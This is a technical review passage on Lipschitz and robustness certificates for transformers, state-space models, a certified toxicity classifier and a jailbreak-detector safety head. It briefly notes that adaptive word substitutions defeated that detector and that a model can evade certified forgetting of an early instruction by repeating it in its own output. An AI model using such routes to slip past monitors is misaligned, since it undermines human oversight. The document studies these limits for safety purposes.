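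An attention block's constant is 16⁴ times the squared norm of its input. Multiplying over all the layers gives about 10²⁷⁴, close to the reported 10²⁶⁴. The squared activation norms contribute about 220 of the 274 powers of ten. With a cap of 8, the same estimate gives 10¹³⁷, compared with a reported 10¹³⁴.

In practice, the activation norms stay far below their limits. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest single entry of any activation was 160, so no RMS norm exceeded 160, since a vector's RMS norm cannot exceed its largest entry. If 160 were a proven limit at every depth, the estimate would fall from 10²⁷⁴ to about 10¹⁰⁶. Most of the exponent therefore comes from loose bounds on activation size, but tightening those bounds alone would still leave the certificate useless. The rest of the exponent comes from assuming that every layer stretches the same small difference by the largest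 possible factor.

The gap between the remaining 10¹⁰⁶ and the model's true sensitivity is unknown. Newhouse and colleagues attacked their small image classifiers but report no attacks on the transformers, so there is no lower bound on sensitivity to compare with the 10¹⁰⁶.

### Constraint or accounting?

A classifier can meet a Lipschitz bound without losing accuracy. Dividing all of the largest model's final scores by 10²⁶⁴ would give it a constant of 1 and leave its answers unchanged. But the margin between the best and second-best scores would shrink by the same factor, so the certificate would protect against no larger input changes than before. The protection depends on the size of the margin relative to the bound, and the results for the 145-million-parameter models include only accuracy.

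The drop from 36.2 to 21.2 per cent comes mainly from the caps, since both models have the same architecture, method of enforcement and amount of text. The comparison doesn't show whether low sensitivity itself causes a drop. The product rule requires a separate cap on each matrix, and these caps also exclude networks in which one layer stretches a direction that the next one shrinks, even if the network as a whole is very smooth.

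Massai and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on a much simpler task. They generated data from a linear system with eight state coordinates and a gain of exactly 3, then fitted both versions of their linear core under bounds from 1 to 12. The complete version had a much lower error than the diagonal version at every bound, and it recovered the gain of 3 when the bound was somewhat above 3. The diagonal version had a gain well below 3 even when the bound was far higher. Both versions guarantee the same bound, so the extra error comes from how the diagonal version enforces it. Harder optimisation may contribute, but the low gain under loose bounds suggests that the diagonal version's stricter conditions exclude good solutions.

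Theory also indicates that a Lipschitz constraint alone does not make a transformer inexpressive. Furuya and colleagues design both their feed-forward layer and their attention layer as gradient-descent steps on convex functions. The attention layer subtracts a weighted average of the vectors Ay from the current token (the query), where y runs over the context and the matrix A also determines the attention scores. If the step size is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖², the layer has Lipschitz constant 1 in the query when the context is fixed. Its Lipschitz constant in the context is finite but need not be 1.

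They prove that networks of such layers can approximate, to any accuracy, every function that has a single numerical output, constant 1 in the query, and a chosen constant C in the context. The approximating networks satisfy the same two constraints. The result holds for tokens in a closed and bounded set and does not depend on the number of tokens.

The theorem leaves a gap for certification because it does not limit the norms of the linear maps at the network's input and output. It only requires the network as a whole to satisfy the constraints, so an approximating network may be as smooth as required while the product of its layer bounds is much larger. Furuya and colleagues also note that the permitted step size depends on the set of inputs that reaches each layer, which is hard to determine, and that models with several outputs need a new proof. The theorem does not establish that a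 good language model can have a small constant. Such a model has to respond to a single word such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build image classifiers without attention, with up to 2 billion parameters, from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts some channels by one position. It uses shifts because the paper proves that a convolution on a single channel that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels. All these operations have Lipschitz constant 1, and almost everywhere a block preserves the length of small changes exactly, so the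 product rule loses nothing before the final pooling.

Keeping the matrices orthogonal normally takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues use a short series approximation to move each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Certifying an image then takes only one run of the network. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, no perturbation of Euclidean length up to the score margin divided by √2 can change the predicted class.

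They trained separate models for two perturbation sizes on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For perturbations up to 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0 per cent of images correctly and certified 41.2 per cent as both correct and stable. For perturbations up to 1, the figures were 41.0 and 22.4 per cent. The best earlier Lipschitz model in their comparison certified 14.2 per cent at the larger size. The gain was slight at the smaller size, where an earlier model with 86 million parameters and extra generated training images had certified 40.7 per cent.

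Ordinary image classifiers exceed 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so a large accuracy gap remains even when the layer bounds combine almost without loss. Part of the gap may arise because each block must preserve distances exactly, which is stricter than having a Lipschitz constant of 1 and prevents the block from reducing small, irrelevant differences between images. Larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy. On a 400-class subset, with perturbations up to 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. LipNeXt keeps its bounds exact by mixing positions in the same way for every image, so the method does not apply to attention or selective layers, where the mixing depends on the input. Brau and colleagues report that no transformer has yet been certified for perturbations as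 large as those that convolutional models can handle.

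## Judging what a certificate says about a language model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and under the simplest decoding rule it outputs the token with the highest one. A gain L limits how far the scores can move, so it also limits when the winner can change. Suppose the input changes by a Euclidean distance r. The vector of scores then moves by at most Lr. In the worst case, the whole movement lowers the winner and raises its closest rival by equal amounts, which narrows the gap between them by √2 Lr. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

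r < m/(√2 L),

where m, the margin, is its lead over the runner-up.

With a margin of 1, the winner is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. If L is 10, that choice is safe against changes smaller than 0.07. If L is 10²⁶⁴, the bound for the largest weight-capped transformer of Newhouse and colleagues, the safe distance is about 10⁻²⁶⁴. Luo and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee for every p-norm. In the sup-norm, a change of size r can move each of the two scores by the full Lr, so the safe distance is the margin divided by 2L instead of √2L.

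How far each token may move within the safe distance depends on how L measures a change of text. If the gain is in the largest-token norm, a safe distance of 0.07 lets every token move by 0.07 at once. If it is in the energy norm, 0.07 limits the norm of the change across the whole text, so 10,000 tokens that all move equally can move by only 0.0007 each. If the gain is local and holds only for changes up to 0.001, the safe distance is at most 0.001, even when the formula gives 0.07.

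Many models sample the next token at random according to the scores instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. For these models, a gain limits how much the probabilities can change. As with attention weights, if every score changes by at most η, each token's probability changes by a factor between e^{−2η} and e^{2η}.

### How far apart real tokens are

Most token vectors are far apart. *LLaCO* (2026) reports that in eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, between 94.8 and 99.9 per cent of token pairs are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. If we scale the vectors to length 1, the two vectors in such a pair are between 1.34 and 1.48 apart, so a safe distance of 0.07 is about a twentieth of the distance between them.

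With L = 10, covering the full distance of 1.48 would require a margin of 21, which makes the winner more than a billion times as likely as the runner-up. In the largest-token norm, a safe distance of 1.48 would also allow every token in the text to change at once into almost any other, so the model would have to give the same answer to a huge range of unrelated texts. The energy norm is more suitable because a distance of 1.48 allows one typical replacement but not two.

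*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies which tokens an attention head favours when every coordinate of the input may move by 0.001 to 0.002. In the small model BERT-tiny, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart. The certified changes are therefore at most 7 per cent of the smallest change that replaces one token with another.

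If a certified ball's radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the original is the only text in the ball, so the certificate doesn't cover any edits to it. The other points in the ball are vectors that no sequence of words produces. They matter for rounding errors or for inputs that can change gradually, such as sound and images. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about a radius derived from robustness to weight changes. Only a small fraction of token substitutions have a negligible effect on the output, and a change of tokens can exceed the certified radius.

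Insertions fit even less well, because adding one word at the start moves every later token by one position, and a position-by-position comparison then finds a change almost everywhere. *Edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, avoids this. LipsLev trains convolutional text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in edit distance. If one edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 1, a lead of 2.5 survives any two edits.

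Edit distance does not measure meaning. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", which can change what a sentence means. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a paraphrase can be many edits away and keep its meaning. The paper therefore adds a distance based on sentence vectors, but different models give different distances between the same sentences, so a guarantee stated in that distance depends on the model that supplies the vectors.

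Zhang and colleagues try another set of inputs, made up of all mixtures of five paraphrases of a sentence. A certificate for this set covers real changes in wording, but not a sixth paraphrase that lies outside the set.

Direct testing may be enough when only one token is replaced. A prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 5 million variants, which a small model can run through one by one. Two replacements give more than 10¹³ variants, so a proof is more useful, provided it covers the jumps these replacements cause.

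### Answers that become inputs

Each token a model produces joins the input for the next. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, its answer stays word for word the same after a change to the prompt, provided the change is below the safe distance at every step. The smallest margin therefore sets the safe distance for the whole answer. With L = 10, a margin of 0.001 at just one step out of 1,000 reduces that distance to 0.00007.

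Once one token differs, the next input jumps by about 1.4, and the bound no longer covers the rest of the answer. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) measures the divergence of two continuations as their edit distance divided by the length of the longer one. A margin certificate can guarantee a divergence of exactly 0, but not a small one such as 0.1, because it doesn't limit what follows the first differing token.

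Random sampling makes the loss more gradual. If every score moves by at most η at each step, the probability of any n-token answer changes by a factor of at most e^{2ηn}. For η = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, this bound is about 7.4.

### A certified toxicity classifier

A small classifier that screens the prompt is easier to certify than the language model itself. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies such classifiers, called safety heads. The proof concerns one that detects toxic online comments. It reads up to 64 words, each as a vector of 32 numbers, with the fixed linear recurrence

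h_t = A h_{t−1} + B u_t,

whose state has 8 coordinates. It labels a comment toxic if the final score, C h_t + D u_t, is positive.

To certify a comment, Thapliyal lets every number in every word vector move by up to δ and computes an interval for each coordinate of the state, word by word. The comment passes if the interval for the score lies entirely on the correct side of zero. Training penalizes A when its largest row sum (the sum of the absolute values in a row) exceeds 1. If the largest row sum is below 1, the recurrence contracts in the sup-norm. The penalty lowered this sum from 1.091 to 0.999 and raised the share of correctly classified comments that passed.

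| Largest change δ | Certified without penalty | Certified with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.0002 | 31.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 12.7% |

Thapliyal compares these changes with the distances between word vectors. A δ of 0.0001 is much smaller than the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A δ of about 0.001 is large enough to reach the closest synonyms, but only a quarter of the comments pass at that value. Small margins are the main obstacle. Correctly classified toxic comments score 0.14 on average, while at δ = 0.001 the interval for most examples extends 0.11 to 0.18 to each side.

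The paper reports a sharp transition at a row sum of 1 and says that this matches the theory, but for comments this short the theory predicts a gradual change. If a is the row sum, the bound on the state's interval after 64 words is proportional to 1 + a + … + a⁶³. This sum is 47 for a = 0.99, 64 for a = 1, 89 for a = 1.01 and about 2,900 for a = 1.091. By this bound, lowering the row sum from 1.091 to 1.01 would bring most of the benefit. The two tests of comment length also give inconsistent results. The share for the classifier without the penalty falls to zero by 32 words in one test but is still 42 per cent at 64 words in the other.

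Thapliyal builds a jailbreak detector on the same idea, but the proof does not cover it. The detector has two state-space layers, a layer normalisation and about 54,000 parameters. A linear probe on the same embeddings detected harmful prompts at least as well, and adaptive word substitutions usually defeated the detector on direct requests.

The probe is easier to certify than the detector, although Thapliyal still sees an advantage in the detector on the grounds that no certificate is available for the probe. The probe averages the token vectors and takes a weighted sum, so a change of at most δ in every entry moves its score by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing the size of the score by that sum gives the exact safe distance. Brau and colleagues give linear classifiers as their example of a model that is trivial to certify, though the certified distances can be tiny.

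### Is the row-sum condition exact?

According to Thapliyal, a row sum of 1 is the exact threshold between classifiers that allow certification and those that do not. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) is a counterexample, with a largest row sum of 2. If each coordinate also receives its own input with an error of up to δ, the second coordinate's error never exceeds δ, because it does not depend on past values. The first coordinate receives twice the previous value of the second, so its error never exceeds δ + 2δ = 3δ, and the intervals stop widening after two steps.

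A row sum below 1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The row sum also depends on the choice of units. Measuring the first coordinate in units five times as large changes the 2 in the matrix to 0.4 without changing the system. If input errors reach every coordinate, the intervals stay bounded exactly when the largest eigenvalue of |A|, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1 in magnitude. For the matrix above, that eigenvalue is 0.

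Thapliyal also describes the intervals as exact because the model is linear. Each step does give the tightest interval for each coordinate, given the intervals before it. But the method then treats the coordinates as independent, even when their errors come from the same input and partly cancel. Leaving aside the direct path D, it puts the half-width of the score's interval at δ times the sum of all entries of

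|C| |A|^k |B|, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The true half-width uses |C A^k B| instead, taking the absolute value after the multiplication. The two results agree if no entry is negative, but can differ greatly if the signs are mixed. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.6) rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85 per cent of its length. If both coordinates receive an input error of up to δ at each step, the true error in each never exceeds 7.9δ, but the step-by-step intervals grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step and reach 580,000δ after 64 steps.

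The intervals always contain the true range, so the comments that passed are safe. The others may be safe too, which makes the rise from 41 to 59 per cent harder to interpret. The penalty shrinks the same absolute values that the interval method adds up, so part of the rise may come from intervals that fit the true range more closely. The exact width of that range would be easy to compute, because for a linear model it is the same for every comment of a given length and requires only 64 short vectors C A^k B.

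### What certified forgetting says about distant text

A proof that a layer forgets its starting state also limits how much an old token can affect the output through that state, because the token's contribution decays at the same rate. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a diagonal layer with inputs from a closed and bounded set, the derivative of an output with respect to an earlier input shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. The rate depends on the largest transition the inputs allow, so a tiny softplus timescale can again make the bound useless.

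Measured influence in Mamba falls quickly, roughly exponentially with distance, in models of several sizes, both before and during training. Wang and colleagues also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two models with 7 billion parameters to retrieve it. Mistral, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Mamba-Codestral did better when it was near the end than when it was near the beginning.

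Forgetting old inputs does not make a model robust to changes in recent ones. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers that read CIFAR-10 images as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then replaced the first or last 32 pixels with noise. Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Model | Clean images | First 32 pixels corrupted | Last 32 pixels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
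| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Damage to the start of the sequence hardly affected Mamba's accuracy, but damage to the end reduced it almost to chance. H3, an older state-space design, lost far less accuracy, so the effect varies between recurrent models. A forgetting certificate would correctly describe Mamba's insensitivity to the early pixels but would not reveal its sensitivity to the last 32.

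For a language model, such a certificate could limit the effect of a malicious instruction in a document that the model read long ago. The same limit would apply to a safety instruction at the start of the conversation.

Stacking layers delays forgetting. If a layer keeps 99 per cent of its state at every token, a token's influence in that layer is greatest at once and halves every 69 tokens. At the end of a chain of 48 such layers, the influence peaks only after about 4,650 tokens, because each layer passes on a delayed and smoothed copy. The influence eventually fades exponentially, but the decay rate of one layer is a poor guide to when that fading begins.

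A model can get around the limit by repeating an early instruction in its own answer, which makes the instruction recent input again. The proof compares runs that receive the same tokens, so the limit does not apply to information the model carries forward by writing it down.

A stable state does not guarantee good performance on long texts. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the states of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. On a collection of books, the largest state norm was 159 at 1,000 tokens, 876 at 8,000, 1,241 at 16,000 and 1,243 at 64,000. They describe this as divergence, but the norm barely grew after 16,000 tokens, so the figures are compatible with a bounded state. Mamba's performance nevertheless deteriorates on texts longer than those in its training. A certified bound may allow states far larger than any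 that occurred in training, and the later layers may handle such states badly.

### What one softmax layer changes

Many current open-weight models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of softmax attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H. In Qwen3.5, every fourth layer is softmax attention and the rest are Gated DeltaNet. Granite-4.0-H has 40 layers, of which 4 are softmax and the rest Mamba-2. *HydraHead* (2026) also cites Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid, both from 2026. The newest examples are five small models that the research institute Ai2 announced on 30 November 2026 in *Introducing Olmicro*. They use one softmax layer for every four Gated DeltaNet layers, as oaoage's Japanese news item *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) explains.

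Not every developer has adopted the Qwen recipe. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) tested it for a model that works inside code editors and found it slower on short texts. The report attributes this to immature software, and the developers intend to try again.

A single softmax layer with access to the whole text invalidates a claim that the entire model forgets exponentially, because a later query can retrieve any earlier token. The output can then depend on that token even if every recurrent layer has forgotten it. At 64,000 tokens, the largest Olmicro model needs an estimated 1.55 GiB for its context, compared with 7.50 GiB for a model of the same size that uses attention throughout. The ratio is about one fifth, which is also the share of Olmicro's layers that use softmax, so nearly all of that memory probably holds keys and values.

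Experiments confirm that hybrids use this route. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, then tested whether they could find a sentence hidden in a longer text. All three failed completely. Repeating the text and the question, which can help purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

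Zeng and colleagues show that recurrent layers contribute to retrieval, contrary to Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that they contribute nothing. They gave models a short dictionary and asked for the value of one entry. Removing only the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less, even with all softmax layers intact. In Qwen3.5-9B, they also replaced the output of one block of recurrent layers at the final position with the output from a prompt about a different entry. The model then gave the other entry's value in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. The recurrent layers thus determine which entry the softmax layer retrieves.

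A forgetting certificate that covers only the recurrent layers could show that the query depends mainly on recent text, such as the user's question, but it would not limit how old the retrieved passage may be.

When attention is restricted to a window, a certificate for the recurrent layers can again support a claim about the whole model. The attention layers in RecurrentGemma reach back only 2,048 tokens. The version with 2 billion parameters has eight such layers, so information can travel at most about 16,000 tokens through attention alone. Information from further back must travel part of the way through recurrent states. If those states have a guaranteed rate of decay and the other layers have bounded gains, the influence of sufficiently distant text must fade exponentially.

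### Where a certificate can help

These proofs suit numerical errors well because such errors are small changes to vectors. Storing a token vector in bfloat16 moves it by at most 0.4 per cent of its length. If the vectors have length 1 and the model has a gain of 10 in the largest-token norm, this rounding cannot change any choice with a margin above 0.06, though rounding inside the layers might. The calculation is not useful for a large transformer with a bound like 10²⁶⁴.

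On long streams of data, a bound on the state can rule out overflow, and guaranteed forgetting can ensure that the effect of a brief fault eventually fades. Neither guarantee requires the whole model to have a small gain. An operator of a sensor or trading system could use both alongside ordinary accuracy tests, which would have to include streams as long as those the system processes in use.

Small monitors are also realistic candidates, particularly linear ones, whose safe distances are exact. But if a monitor reads a large model's internal activations, its certificate covers only changes to those activations. Changing one word of the prompt may move them much further than the certificate allows, and there is usually no useful bound on how far they move. Thapliyal's certified shares also leave out misclassified comments. Brau and colleagues recommend reporting the share of all examples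 that are both correctly classified and certified. If a classifier were right on 80 per cent of comments and 59 per cent of those were certified, its score would be 47 per cent.

In control loops, the inputs are measurements rather than words, and engineers can often state how large a disturbance to expect. The small-gain theorem can guarantee that the whole loop is stable if the proven gains of the controller and the plant are small enough.

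Certificates can also help researchers check claims about how a model works. Earlier research labelled two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 as detectors of repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with changes of up to 0.0005 per coordinate. One head provably kept its focus on the same token in every prompt, and the other did so in only 1.7 per cent of prompts. These first-layer results are fully proved, but the results for deeper layers rely on a sampled estimate of the error, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not certificates in the strict sense.

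These guarantees do not cover whether an answer is true or what goals a system pursues. Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction is stable but may be wrong, in which case the model remains wrong for every input in the ball. A model that gives the same false answer to every question has a gain of 0, the smallest possible. A stable controller may reliably steer a robot to a place nobody wanted it to go, and a model that deceives its users may have a bounded state and forget old inputs at a guaranteed rate.
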